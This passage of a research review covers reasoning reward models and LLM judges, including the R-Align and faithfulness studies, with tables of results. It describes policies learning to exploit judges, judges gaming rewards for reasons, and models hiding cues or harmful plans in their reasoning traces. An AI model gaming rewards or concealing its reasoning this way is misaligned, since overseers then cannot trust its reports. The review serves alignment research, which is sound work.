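Rewarding only the reasons did not work. The judge learned to give verdicts inconsistent with its own reasons, because nothing rewarded it for choosing the right response. Training can therefore improve a model's reasons without making it base its verdicts on them.

### Equal accuracy and unequal policies

*R-Align*, by researchers at StepFun and Tsinghua University, also appeared in February 2026 and examined more closely how unsound reasons affect a policy. It first took two equally accurate reward models, the 32-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model (RRM-32B) and the general model Qwen3-14B, and used each to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. On separate tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B also kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

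The paper attributes the difference to spurious correctness, meaning a right verdict with an unsound rationale. In its example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. Response A is sympathetic and uses bullet points, while Response B lectures the user about the amygdala. The judge rightly prefers A, but for its bullet points. The paper defines two measures:

spurious correctness = right verdicts with an unsound rationale / all right verdicts

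fidelity score = right verdicts with a sound rationale / all cases

The fidelity score equals accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness). On HelpSteer3, this gives 0.747 × 0.410 = 0.31 for RRM-32B and 0.741 × 0.600 = 0.44 for Qwen3-14B. The table shows the percentages for all three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Spurious, RRM-32B | Spurious, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
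| HelpSteer3 | 74.7 | 74.1 | 59.0 | 40.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5 | 87.9 | 36.7 | 20.1 |
| PPE Preference | 65.1 | 65.2 | 62.4 | 36.9 |

If a judge gives higher scores to answers with bullet points, a policy trained on it can earn reward by adding them without improving its advice. This would explain the collapse, but the two reward models differ in size and training as well as in their reasons, so one comparison can't establish the cause.

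For broader evidence, the paper correlates the reward models' benchmark results with the average scores of the policies trained on them. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none. Accuracy had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 across the three benchmarks, compared with 0.92 to 0.96 for the fidelity score.

The contrast comes from only seven reward models, RRM-32B and six versions of Qwen3, and depends heavily on RRM-32B. That model had normal accuracy but the lowest fidelity score, and the policy trained with it collapsed. Without RRM-32B, the figures in the paper's tables give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Fidelity still predicts better on every benchmark, but by a much smaller margin.

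### Training against spurious correctness

The training method in *R-Align* gives a reward model a score of 1 if its verdict is right and its rationale agrees with a reference, and 0 otherwise. A grading model picks out the decisive points in the reference, checks whether the rationale states them, and outputs yes or no. GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model, did the grading during training because using Gemini-3-Pro, the paper's main grader, would have cost too much.

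For the 14-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer3, outcome-only training raised accuracy from 74.1 to 75.5 per cent, but it also raised spurious correctness from 40.0 to 46.9 per cent. *R-Align* raised accuracy to 76.3 per cent and cut spurious correctness to 29.2 per cent. The rise in spurious correctness under outcome-only training supports Wang and colleagues' finding that reasons decay under such training. The decay was much weaker at 8 billion parameters, where spurious correctness fell by about one point on HelpSteer3 and rose by one or two points on the other benchmarks.

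The next table shows how the policy, Qwen3-8B, scored before training and after training with four of these reward models.

| Test | Before | Outcome-only, 8B | R-Align, 8B | Outcome-only, 14B | R-Align, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.6 | 73.7 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.6 | 58.3 | 64.2 | 64.8 | 67.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 60.9 | 58.7 | 59.0 | 57.1 | 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.8 | 47.4 | 51.5 | 50.1 | 49.4 |
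| IFBench (exact instructions) | 32.0 | 30.3 | 26.9 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| WildBench (general requests) | 72.8 | 84.3 | 89.2 | 88.1 | 92.6 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (general requests) | 26.5 | 53.1 | 59.5 | 55.9 | 60.2 |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 42.9 | 55.0 | 51.7 | 51.7 | 55.7 |
| Average | 53.9 | 57.6 | 59.7 | 59.4 | 61.7 |

The 14-billion-parameter *R-Align* model raised the policy's average by 7.8 points, but all of the gain came from the last three tests, and the policy did slightly worse than before on the other five. With the smaller *R-Align* model, the IFBench score fell by 5.1 points, more than with outcome-only training. The paper describes such losses as a common side effect of training on general conversation and notes that *R-Align* mostly reduced them. On AIME 2025, for example, the policy lost 3.4 points with the smaller *R-Align* model and 9.3 with its outcome-only counterpart.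 *R-Align* beat outcome-only training in 12 of 16 comparisons and tied in one, so "consistently" overstates its advantage.

### Gemini as author, grader and contestant

The fidelity score depends on the reference reasons, and in *R-Align* Gemini-3-Pro wrote all of them. For HelpSteer3, it merged the comments of human experts into one explanation. The other two benchmarks have only labels, so Gemini read each label and explained why the preferred response was better.

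Gemini-3-Pro then graded every model's rationales, including its own, against these references, and had the lowest spurious correctness on all three benchmarks. Its rates were 5.6, 1.7 and 1.6 per cent, compared with 11.7, 3.4 and 6.9 for the next best model, GPT-5 with thinking on. Gemini may have given the soundest reasons, but it also had an advantage, because two explanations from one model are likely to stress the same points. On PPE Preference, Gemini's verdicts were right only 62.7 per cent of the time, less often than Qwen3-14B's, but almost none of its right verdicts counted as spurious.

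People checked Gemini's grading on 53 of Qwen3-14B's rationales and mostly agreed with it (an F1 score of 0.90). But they took the references as given, and none of the 53 rationales was Gemini's own. The check supports Gemini's grading of other models but can't rule out either problem.

References written from a label can also be rationalisations, because Gemini was instructed to justify the label even if the responses differed only in minor matters such as tone. When an annotator's preference was close to arbitrary, a judge that fails to reproduce the rationalisation still counts as unsound.

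Some of the paper's results also conflict with its general claims. It reports that models show markedly less spurious correctness when they think before answering. This holds for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-4B, but DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose with thinking on, from 24.9 to 29.5 per cent on HelpSteer3, from 13.9 to 18.9 on RewardBench 2 and from 24.0 to 26.2 on PPE Preference. The paper also finds that more capable models give sounder reasons, yet GPT-OSS-120B had a rate of 37.9 per cent on HelpSteer3, compared with 34.9 for a thinking model with 4 billion parameters.

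The paper concedes that a preference may have several valid justifications and that strict matching to the references could penalise a good one. It argues that this rarely happens in practice, because the strongest models agree closely with the references. That agreement suggests that many cases have one obvious deciding factor, but it may also mean that strong language models tend to explain preferences in similar ways. Strict matching could still penalise a judge whose reason is valid but unusual.

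### The price of human reasons

Human explanations avoid most of these problems, but they are scarce. Wang and colleagues argue that collecting them adds little work, because good annotation projects already ask annotators to explain their choices so that they choose more carefully. The annotators only have to list their reasons as separate points. Still, they accept that the need for such data limits their method. Wang and colleagues are also wary of having models write the reasons, since even the strongest models recovered less than 40 per cent of the human ones. *R-Align* used model-written reasons for most of its training data and acknowledges that its method can't be better than the human comments or the model that replaces them.

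*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, which another Alibaba team published in January 2026, tries to make a limited supply of human reasons go further. It found flawed critiques behind 26 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right verdicts, 34 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44 per cent of those from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1. Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques. The paper therefore gives credit for reasons only when the verdict is right:

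- a wrong verdict earns 0
- a right verdict earns 1
- a right verdict whose main points are similar enough to the human ones earns 1 + λ, where λ is at most 1

Sound reasons are a bonus here, whereas in *R-Align* they are a condition of any reward. The difference shows in the earlier example of a judge that writes eight rationales about the price of 12 pens. Six reach the right verdict, and suppose that three of these name the error in 12 × 3 while the other three praise the layout. The table gives the advantages if GRPO scales the rewards within the group and λ is 1. (*R-Align* used a different algorithm, so its column only illustrates the rule.)

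| Rationale | Outcome-only | Reasons as a condition | Reasons as a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, names the error | +0.58 | +1.29 | +1.12 |
| Right verdict, praises the layout | +0.58 | −0.77 | −0.16 |
| Wrong verdict | −1.73 | −0.77 | −1.44 |

Both rules stop training from reinforcing praise for layout. Under the condition, a right verdict with a bad reason receives no more reward than a wrong verdict, while under the bonus it still receives more. The bonus seems safer when the reference reasons are unreliable, because a judge that gives a valid reason missing from the references still receives most of its reward.

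For comparisons without human critiques, the paper trains a separate model to predict the reward from the judge's critique. This model learns from the comparisons that have human critiques and keeps learning as the judge changes. A version that stopped learning before the judge's training began became steadily less accurate. Using the bonus where human critiques existed and rewarding only the outcome elsewhere worked worse than using no bonus, probably because critiques of the same quality then earned different rewards in different parts of the data.

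A 7-billion-parameter judge trained with this method averaged 63.4 per cent over seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6 for an outcome-only judge, trained without the reward for reasons. (The paper gives the first figure as 64.8, but its seven scores average 63.4.) The effect was larger when the judges chose among outputs. On HumanEval+, a programming test, a single attempt by the policy succeeded 77.1 per cent of the time. Letting the outcome-only judge choose among eight attempts lowered this to 75.0, while the new judge raised it to 86.0. Policies trained with the new judge won 52 per cent and lost 39 per cent of comparisons against policies trained with the outcome-only judge. Their responses were shorter, so the new judge was not simply rewarding length.

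A judge can exploit the reward for reasons. When the reward depended only on the share of human-raised points that the critique covered, the judge learned to list as many criticisms as it could. The team switched to the F1 score, which also penalises extra points. Late in training, the judge began to repeat the same criticism, so the team told the grader to check for repetition first. Both failures raised the training reward while the verdicts got worse. Average precision doesn't penalise surplus reasons at the end of a list, so it may also encourage a judge to list too many criticisms.

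### Grading reasons without a reference

A grader that could work without reference reasons would remove the need to collect them. The Alibaba team tested this approach on 49 critiques that people had marked as correct or incorrect. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73 per cent of the time when asked directly whether each critique was correct, and 92 per cent of the time when it compared the critique's main points with a human critique. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 49 and 86 per cent. The sample is small, but the differences are large enough to suggest that general models are poor at grading reasons without a reference. The DeepSeek meta-verifier had the advantages of training on experts' grades and checking specific claims about a proof.

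*Judging the Justification* (2026) nevertheless works without references. It assesses whether a rationale is valid and whether it supports the verdict. When several rationales reach the same right verdict, it pairs a stronger one with a weaker one for training. In the pens example, a rationale that identifies the faulty multiplication could be preferred to one that praises the layout. The paper reports better verdicts and rationales for two families of models. Its results depend on the grader's ability to recognise a good reason, and the Alibaba test calls that ability into question.

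Li and colleagues also use human experts' reasons, but as feedback. One model marks which of the experts' points the reward model's critique misses or contradicts. The reward model then revises the critique using these notes, without being shown which response the experts preferred. The notes may still reveal the preference, since a note like "Response B's multiplication result is wrong" makes it easy to guess.

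### Sound reasons that need not decide the verdict

These methods all test whether the reasons are true or whether they are the right ones, but not whether the reasons determined the verdict. In the pens example, a judge that named the arithmetic error but based its choice on layout would still earn the full reward from Wang and colleagues' formula and from *R-Align*.

Requiring both a right verdict and sound reasons makes them occur together more often. A judge can achieve this by basing its verdict on its reasons, or by learning two separate skills: choosing the response that annotators prefer and writing the explanation they would write. The judge that Wang and colleagues rewarded only for its reasons had learned the second skill without connecting it to its verdicts. The better policies in *R-Align* are indirect evidence that its judge's verdicts depended less on superficial features,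 but they don't show that the written reasons produced those verdicts.

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) comes closest to addressing this. Its judge writes its own criteria, decides which response is better on each, and then gives an overall preference. The judge can still pick Response A first and then mark A as better on every criterion. To discourage this, the paper trains a second model, the probe, to predict the result for one criterion at a time. The probe is given the request, both responses and that criterion, but not the judge's other decisions or its overall preference. The judge earns a reward for the share of its decisions on the criteria that match the probe's predictions. If it marks A as better on all five criteria and the probe agrees on only three, that share is 0.6.

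The probe stays fixed during training, so the judge can't gradually pull it towards its own preferences. But the probe learned from another model's evaluations and may share that model's mistakes. It also tests each decision separately, not how the judge combines them into an overall preference, so a judge could get every criterion right and still choose the winner based on layout.

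## What policies learn from reward models that reason, 2025 to 2026

A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of responses. Training is a harder test because the policy keeps adapting its responses to the reward model. *R-Align* had found that benchmark accuracy poorly predicted how well a reward model trains a policy. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) asked whether a judge that reasons before scoring trains better policies than one that doesn't.

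### One model to label and to grade

To compare every judge and policy fairly against a single standard, Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as a "gold-standard" judge in place of human annotators. It scored responses to general user requests from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 examples for training smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores.

The non-reasoning judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its score, a step known as distillation. They then trained with GRPO, earning −1 for an invalid score and otherwise

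reward = 1 − (judge's score − gold judge's score)² / 81

A judge that is three points off still earns 0.89, so this reward barely distinguishes a good judge from a very good one. In practice, GRPO mostly fixed the format, and the share of the judges' outputs that were malformed fell from 5–10 per cent to below 1 per cent.

Three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) trained on the judges' scores, using about 117,000 other requests. The gold judge then graded the policies' responses to 1,000 new requests. A full run with a reasoning judge took about 120 hours on 64 processors, half of which ran the judge.

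### Similar agreement, different policies

Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the gold judge using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Before training, the Qwen3 models usually did better when they reasoned first. Training on the gold judge's labels removed most of that advantage. A 14-billion-parameter judge that gave scores without reasoning reached 87.8, slightly above the 85.9 of a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned.

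The two kinds of judge produced very different policies. Policies trained on non-reasoning judges overfitted their judge. Most eventually earned its top score of 9, but their scores from the gold judge rose at first and then fell sharply. A larger judge raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, the usual safeguard against such overfitting, didn't prevent it either.

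Policies trained on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also earned nearly the maximum score from their own judge, but their scores from the gold judge kept rising too, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With the smallest reasoning judge, which has 1.7 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores still declined after peaking, but they peaked higher and fell less than with the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

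When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the policies were earning their high scores by exploiting weaknesses in language-model judges.

The gold judge's scores therefore don't show that these policies had become more helpful. Adding warnings to the judge's prompt didn't solve the problem, and neither did its written reasoning. In one judgment printed in the paper, the reasoning consistently supports the score of 9, but both the reasoning and the score are wrong.

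The problem also extends to Arena-Hard v2, a popular benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy trained on the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.6 per cent on the creative-writing part, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4. It did less well on difficult requests, with 39.1 per cent, and the two Qwen policies didn't reach the same level. This weakens some of the evidence for rewarding reasons, because Wang and colleagues used the creative-writing part to show that their judge trained better policies. Nothing suggests that their policies exploited the grader, but a benchmark score alone can't rule it out.

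### What the judge needed to learn

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out why reasoning made such a difference. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge and how the gold judge's scores for the policies had changed by the end of training.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
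| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Fell |
| 8B, distilled from low-effort reasoning | 79.9 | Fell |
| 8B, distilled from medium-effort reasoning | 86.0 | Mixed |
| 4B, distilled from high-effort reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, distilled from high-effort reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |

Distillation was necessary because judges that learned to reason through GRPO alone, without seeing the gold judge's reasoning, trained policies that overfitted in the same way as policies trained with non-reasoning judges. At 4 billion parameters, leaving out distillation lowered agreement by less than one point, but it was enough to make the policies overfit.

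Rubrics were not a substitute for reasoning. The gold judge wrote a list of criteria for each request, and the 14-billion-parameter judge received that list during training and while scoring the policies. That judge had the highest agreement in the table, but the policies trained with it still overfitted.

Judges that reasoned more produced better policies. The gold judge can reason at low, medium or high effort, and the judges distilled from each setting wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens per verdict, respectively. Policies trained with the low-effort judge overfitted most. Those trained with the medium-effort judge did better, especially when they started from Qwen2.5, but on average they didn't match those trained with the high-effort judge.

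Agreement on a fixed test set can't explain this pattern, since three judges with an agreement of about 86 produced three different results. Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge benefits from supervision of its reasoning as well as its outcomes. Their results also fit a less encouraging explanation, that both kinds of policy learned to exploit their judge and distillation only determined whether the exploits also worked on the gold judge. A small judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning may make the same mistakes, so a policy that learns to exploit the small judge also exploits the gold judge. A judge trained in another way would make different mistakes, so exploits that work on it would fail on the gold judge.

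The second explanation seems more likely for the late, rapid rise in scores, because the policies had found an effective strategy by then. The slow improvement before it may have been genuine. Human ratings of the policies from that earlier period would help show whether it was, because people don't share the gold judge's blind spots.

Reasoning and non-reasoning judges also differed when they compared two responses. With 8 billion parameters, the non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge's choices 90.0 per cent of the time and the reasoning judge 94.8 per cent. Only the policy trained with the reasoning judge kept its high scores from the gold judge, and it again did so by exploiting judges. That policy scored 90.8 per cent on Arena-Hard's creative writing and 86.2 per cent on its difficult requests, almost level with o3 on both. Training took about six times as long as with a judge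 that scores one response at a time, because eight responses to one request form 28 pairs to compare.

Liu and colleagues suggest using several judges at once, updating their prompts as training proceeds, and training judges on outputs designed to fool them. Using several judges would help only if they had different weaknesses, and the same policies also succeeded with GPT-4.1, which suggests that judges share some weaknesses.

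### Rewarding a trace that hides its reasons

The policies in these experiments answered without writing out their reasoning first. If a policy writes a solution trace and the reward model reads it, training also changes the trace to suit the reward model.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, studied what this might do to causal faithfulness. They added a cue to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. When a model switched its answer to B, they checked whether its trace acknowledged the professor's influence. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, did so in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base model. The other two reasoning models did so in 47 and 68 per cent of cases, and the best of seven ordinary models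 did so in 13 per cent.

Chua and Evans suspected that reward models were part of the reason. DeepSeek had trained R1 mainly on whether its final answers were correct, whereas developers of ordinary chat models usually reward the whole output, including any reasoning. To test this, they sampled each reasoning model up to ten times per question and looked for two responses that gave the same cued answer, only one of which acknowledged the cue. GPT-4o, acting as the reward model, separately rated each response from 0 to 10 for how well it followed instructions.

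The table shows the percentage of cases in which the response that hid the cue got the higher rating. In the "black squares" cue, a black square marked the right answer in several examples and then marked an option in the question itself. The "argument" cue was a long case in the prompt for one option, and the "wrong example" cue was a copy of the question in the prompt with a wrong answer.

| Model that wrote the responses | Professor | Black squares | Argument | Wrong example |
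|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 81 | 86 | 65 | 78 |
| QwQ-32B (Qwen) | 84 | 95 | 85 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 | no pairs | 78 | 80 |

Some of these figures come from very few pairs, and the margin of error for DeepSeek-R1 with the wrong example is plus or minus 39 points. Chua and Evans also give overall rates of 63 per cent for Gemini and 71 per cent for Qwen. They don't explain why each of these rates is lower than every figure for the same model in the table. In both sets of figures, GPT-4o preferred the unfaithful response in most pairs.

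They propose that reward models prefer a convincing false account partly because of missing information. A reward model is given one response, with no record of how the policy would have answered without the cue, so an honest remark about the professor's influence may look like a hallucination or a digression. Reward models are also trained on the judgements of people, who may prefer a simple, confident explanation to one full of doubts and changes of mind.

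Suppose a policy writes eight responses that all end in B. Four admit to following the professor and are rated 3, and four invent an argument for B and are rated 7. Under GRPO, the honest responses have an advantage of −1 and the others +1, so the policy learns not to mention the professor. A rule that checks only the answer gives all eight the same reward, so it favours neither group.

Chua and Evans also suggest that answer-based rewards may encourage honesty, because models often reason better about a consideration once they have written it down. A model that mentions the professor can weigh the professor's authority against the other evidence. Length penalties would have the opposite effect. The shorter response in each pair was the unfaithful one 69 per cent of the time for Gemini, 73 per cent for DeepSeek and 82 per cent for Qwen.

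The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. GPT-4o, given a very short prompt, stood in for the reward models that developers had used, and Chua and Evans didn't train a policy on its ratings. Some of the cues came with an instruction not to be influenced by them, so admitting the influence also meant admitting to breaking an instruction. But the preference was just as strong for the professor and black-squares cues, which had no such instruction.

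Another of their results suggests that rewards aren't the whole explanation. DeepSeek had fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate R1's traces, without reinforcement learning for reasoning. This model acknowledged the professor 48 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for an ordinary Llama model of the same size. A model can therefore learn to disclose its influences by imitating traces that include such disclosures.

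GPT-4o's ratings were also partly reasonable. "The professor says B, so I'll say B" is a poor argument, and a reward model that scores soundness should rate it lower. The invented argument for B is usually no better, because most switches were from a right answer to a wrong one, but its faults are harder to see. So rewarding soundness can reduce causal faithfulness when the reward model can't check the reasoning.

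### Traces under outcome rewards

If reward models that read the trace encourage concealment, one option is to reward only the answer. In April 2026, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tested how such rewards affect traces by measuring two properties of them in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

Causal importance asks whether the answer depends on the trace. They cut the trace off after each token and make the model answer at once. If p_k is the probability of its original answer after k tokens and p_T the probability after the full trace of T tokens, then

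causal importance = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. For example, in a 100-token trace for a question with four options, causal importance is 0 if the model would give its answer with a probability of 0.95 from the start. If the probability is 0.25 for the first 50 tokens and 0.95 afterwards, causal importance is 0.21 (using base-2 logarithms).

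The model has to answer immediately, so it can't rewrite the missing reasoning as it could in Du and colleagues' test. However, the measure also depends on where the decisive step comes. In the example, causal importance would be 0.04 if the probability jumped after 10 tokens and 0.38 if it jumped after 90, although the same step decides the answer in both cases. A trace gets a low score if the model reaches the answer early and spends the remaining tokens checking it.

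Sufficiency measures whether a reader could work out the answer from the trace. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The score is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. In the pens example, "12 × 3 = 36, which is over 30, so subtract 5" is sufficient. "Multiply the price by the quantity and apply any discount" is not, because nobody could get £31 from it without the question.

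Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this test is lenient, since a trace can pass with steps missing. Even a trace with no steps can pass if it repeats the details of the problem, such as "12 pens at £3 each, with £5 off orders over £30", because the reader can then solve the problem unaided. The formula also requires only that the reader give the same answer twice, even if that answer differs from the policy's.

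Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle that a program can grade, including geometry, arithmetic and rearranging matrices. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which means the answer to those was nearly settled before the model began its reasoning trace. Both properties tended to stay low where they had started low, and they rose reliably only where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points.

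On geometry problems, the trained model wrote out slopes, line equations and intersections that a reader could check. On matrix puzzles, its accuracy could improve even as its traces turned into vague plans. Yu and colleagues then trained the same model to answer without a trace, and it did about as well or better on the tasks where both properties had ended below 0.15. This is stronger evidence than the scores alone that the traces contributed little on those tasks.

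These models are small, and they can solve many of the short puzzles without writing anything down. A large model working on a long proof probably depends more on its trace. But the result is still relevant to reward models, because a judge trained only on outcomes gets the same kind of reward.

Yu and colleagues found two remedies. Fine-tuning the model on a small number of good traces before reinforcement learning raised both causal importance and sufficiency, which continued to rise during the later training. Adding rewards for these two properties to the reward for a correct answer also improved both, matched the accuracy of outcome rewards alone and needed no expert traces.

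The second result shows that training can raise causal importance and sufficiency without a loss of accuracy. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning improved, because a policy could raise its causal importance by delaying the decisive step and its sufficiency by copying the question into the trace.

### Should training reward the trace at all?

The best argument for rewarding good traces is that outcome rewards alone don't ensure their quality. Outcome rewards didn't prevent wrong steps in Uesato and colleagues' study, and they made traces less informative on almost half of Yu and colleagues' tasks. People can't use a trace to check a policy's work if the trace leaves that work out. *PRIME* showed that rewarding good traces needn't reduce accuracy.

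The best argument against having a reward model grade the policy's trace is that a trace is most useful to an overseer when it contains things the overseer wouldn't like. Chua and Evans point out that a model with faithful traces would probably write down a harmful plan. If the reward model marks such traces down, the policy can earn as much reward by hiding the plan as by dropping it. After that kind of training, a trace that mentions no harmful plan is no longer good evidence that the policy is harmless. A stronger reward model may not help, since Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter policy learned to fool a 120-billion-parameter judge.

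Much of the disagreement depends on what the reward measures. A process reward model for mathematics can check a step against the problem, and "12 × 3 = 38" is wrong however confidently the policy writes it. GPT-4o could not make a similar check in Chua and Evans' test, because nothing in the question shows whether the professor influenced the answer. The case for rewarding traces is therefore strongest where the reward model can check the steps and weakest where it judges how good an explanation sounds.

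A reward for causal importance only partly avoids the problem. It depends on the policy's probabilities rather than on what a reader thinks of the text, so it would penalise a made-up argument for B if the policy had settled on B before writing. But if writing the argument makes the policy confident in B, the argument scores well even though it never mentions the professor.

Sufficiency could make matters worse. An invented argument for B may lead a reader to B without the question, so that trace would probably pass. The honest trace, "The professor chose B, so I will too," would probably fail because it is useless to that reader once the answer is deleted. A policy can therefore score well on both measures while hiding what influenced it.

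Fine-tuning on good traces before reinforcement learning avoids much of this conflict. The policy first learns by imitating examples, and the later reward depends only on the answer, so training doesn't penalise what the policy writes in its reasoning. The examples need to include honest admissions as well as clear steps, and the Llama model trained on R1's traces suggests that a policy can learn both.

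## Do the written reasons decide the verdict? Intervention tests, 2023 to 2026

To find out whether a judge's stated reasons decide its verdict, one has to intervene, for example by altering a label or a sentence in the rationale. Researchers first devised such tests for question-answering models, and most of the tests work on judges with small adjustments.

### Cues, cuts and planted mistakes

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models with hidden cues. According to Tapwal and colleagues' summary, the models often relied on the cue but left it out of their chain of thought. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the test to reasoning models in 2025 and found that they seldom revealed a hint, even when it had clearly influenced the answer. Chua and Evans's remark about the Stanford professor was a cue of this kind.

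For a judge, the cue can be a label on one response, such as "written by an expert". The experimenter moves the label to the other response and looks for verdicts that change even though the rationale does not mention the label.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), however, argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, an expert label might lead a judge to read an ambiguous sentence charitably, and the rationale could report that reading accurately without mentioning the label. Mentions are also hard to count, because a judge may bring up a label only to dismiss it. In the paper, human annotators agreed with only 36 per cent of the cases where GPT-OSS-20B flagged a trace as admitting a hint's influence, compared with 80 per cent for GPT-4o.

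In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) intervened on the reasoning itself, either by cutting it short and making the model answer at once or by inserting a mistake and checking whether the answer changed. Yu and colleagues' causal importance measure is a later version of the cutting test. To test a judge, one could cut its rationale after each sentence and record the probability of each verdict, or change "B gives 12 × 3 as 38" to "B gives 12 × 3 as 36" and check whether a verdict for B becomes more likely.

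Both tests have side effects when developers use them as training rewards. *CRoS* (2026) points out that cutting a chain removes information as well as reasoning, so a changed answer may show only that the model lacked a number it needed. Models trained on rewards based on cutting put less useful information into their chains. Models rewarded for changing their answers after a planted mistake explored less and corrected themselves less often, probably because a model that repairs the mistake keeps its answer and loses the reward. A judge trained this way might stop catching errors in its own rationale.

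A more forceful intervention is to write new reasoning into the trace. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of the 50 lists had an item that almost always appeared, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. They then started the model's private reasoning with a sentence telling it to leave that item out, giving either an absurd reason (hatred of humans) or a mild one (pseudo-scientific groups have misused Einstein's name). The table gives the percentage of lists that still included the item, and the percentage of follow-up answers in which the model gave the real reason for leaving it out.

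| Model | Included, no hint | Included, absurd reason | Included, mild reason | Admitted, absurd | Admitted, mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

The traces can change the answer. But the planted sentence contains a decision ("NO Einstein") as well as a reason, and a model may follow the decision while making little use of the argument for it. Absurd and mild reasons had similar effects in the Qwen models, which suggests that the decision affected the answers more than the reason did. The admission rates may also be too low, because Hao and colleagues describe asking the follow-up question after all 30,000 samples with a hint, which would include those in which the model still named Einstein.

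### Replacing a hundred rationales

The same intervention on a reward model needs better controls. Suppose a reward model has compared 100 pairs of responses, each time writing a rationale and then a verdict. The experimenter keeps the responses, replaces the rationale and lets the model write only the verdict. These counts are invented:

| Replacement text | Verdicts that flip, out of 100 |
|---|---|
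| The same reasons in other words | 4 |
| Reasons for the other response, ending with a statement that it is better | 90 |
| Reasons for the other response, without that statement | 35 |

Replacing the rationale flips 90 verdicts when the replacement names a winner but only 35 when it doesn't, so in most cases the model was copying a conclusion. Rewording the rationale flips four verdicts, which is an estimate of how many flip merely because the text is different. Subtracting these four from the 35 leaves about 31 verdicts that seem to depend on the reasons, with a standard error of about five.

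Even a count of 90 without a stated conclusion would leave open where the original rationale came from. The model may have preferred the neater response first and then written an argument to justify it. A further experiment can test this by swapping the layouts of the two responses. If 60 verdicts flip when the model writes a new rationale, but only 5 flip when it has to keep its old one, then layout affects the verdict mainly by changing which response the rationale argues for. The verdict does depend on the written reasons, but if those reasons mention only arithmetic, a reader can't tell from them that layout influenced which response the model argued for.

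A low count is ambiguous too. If only six verdicts flip, the model may be ignoring its rationale, or it may be rejecting false claims in the replacement. Arguing for the worse response often requires such claims, for example "A gives 12 × 3 as 38", and a good judge should reject them after checking A. Experimenters can distinguish these explanations by using replacement reasons that are true but favour the other response. If the model still never changes its verdict on close cases, it is probably not using the rationale.

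### Labels that judges follow without saying so

Most published tests of judges use cues, which don't require access to the rationale before the verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on pairs of responses with invented labels that gave a source, a date, or the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. For each type of label, it used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts, and ran each pair with the labels both ways round.

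The verdict shift rate for dates is the difference between how often a judge picks the first response when it is labelled new (2025) and when it is labelled old (1950). If a judge picks it 65 times out of 100 with the new label and 35 times with the old one, the shift is 30 points. Flips in opposite directions cancel out, so more than 30 of the 100 verdicts may change. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of explanations that mention the label.

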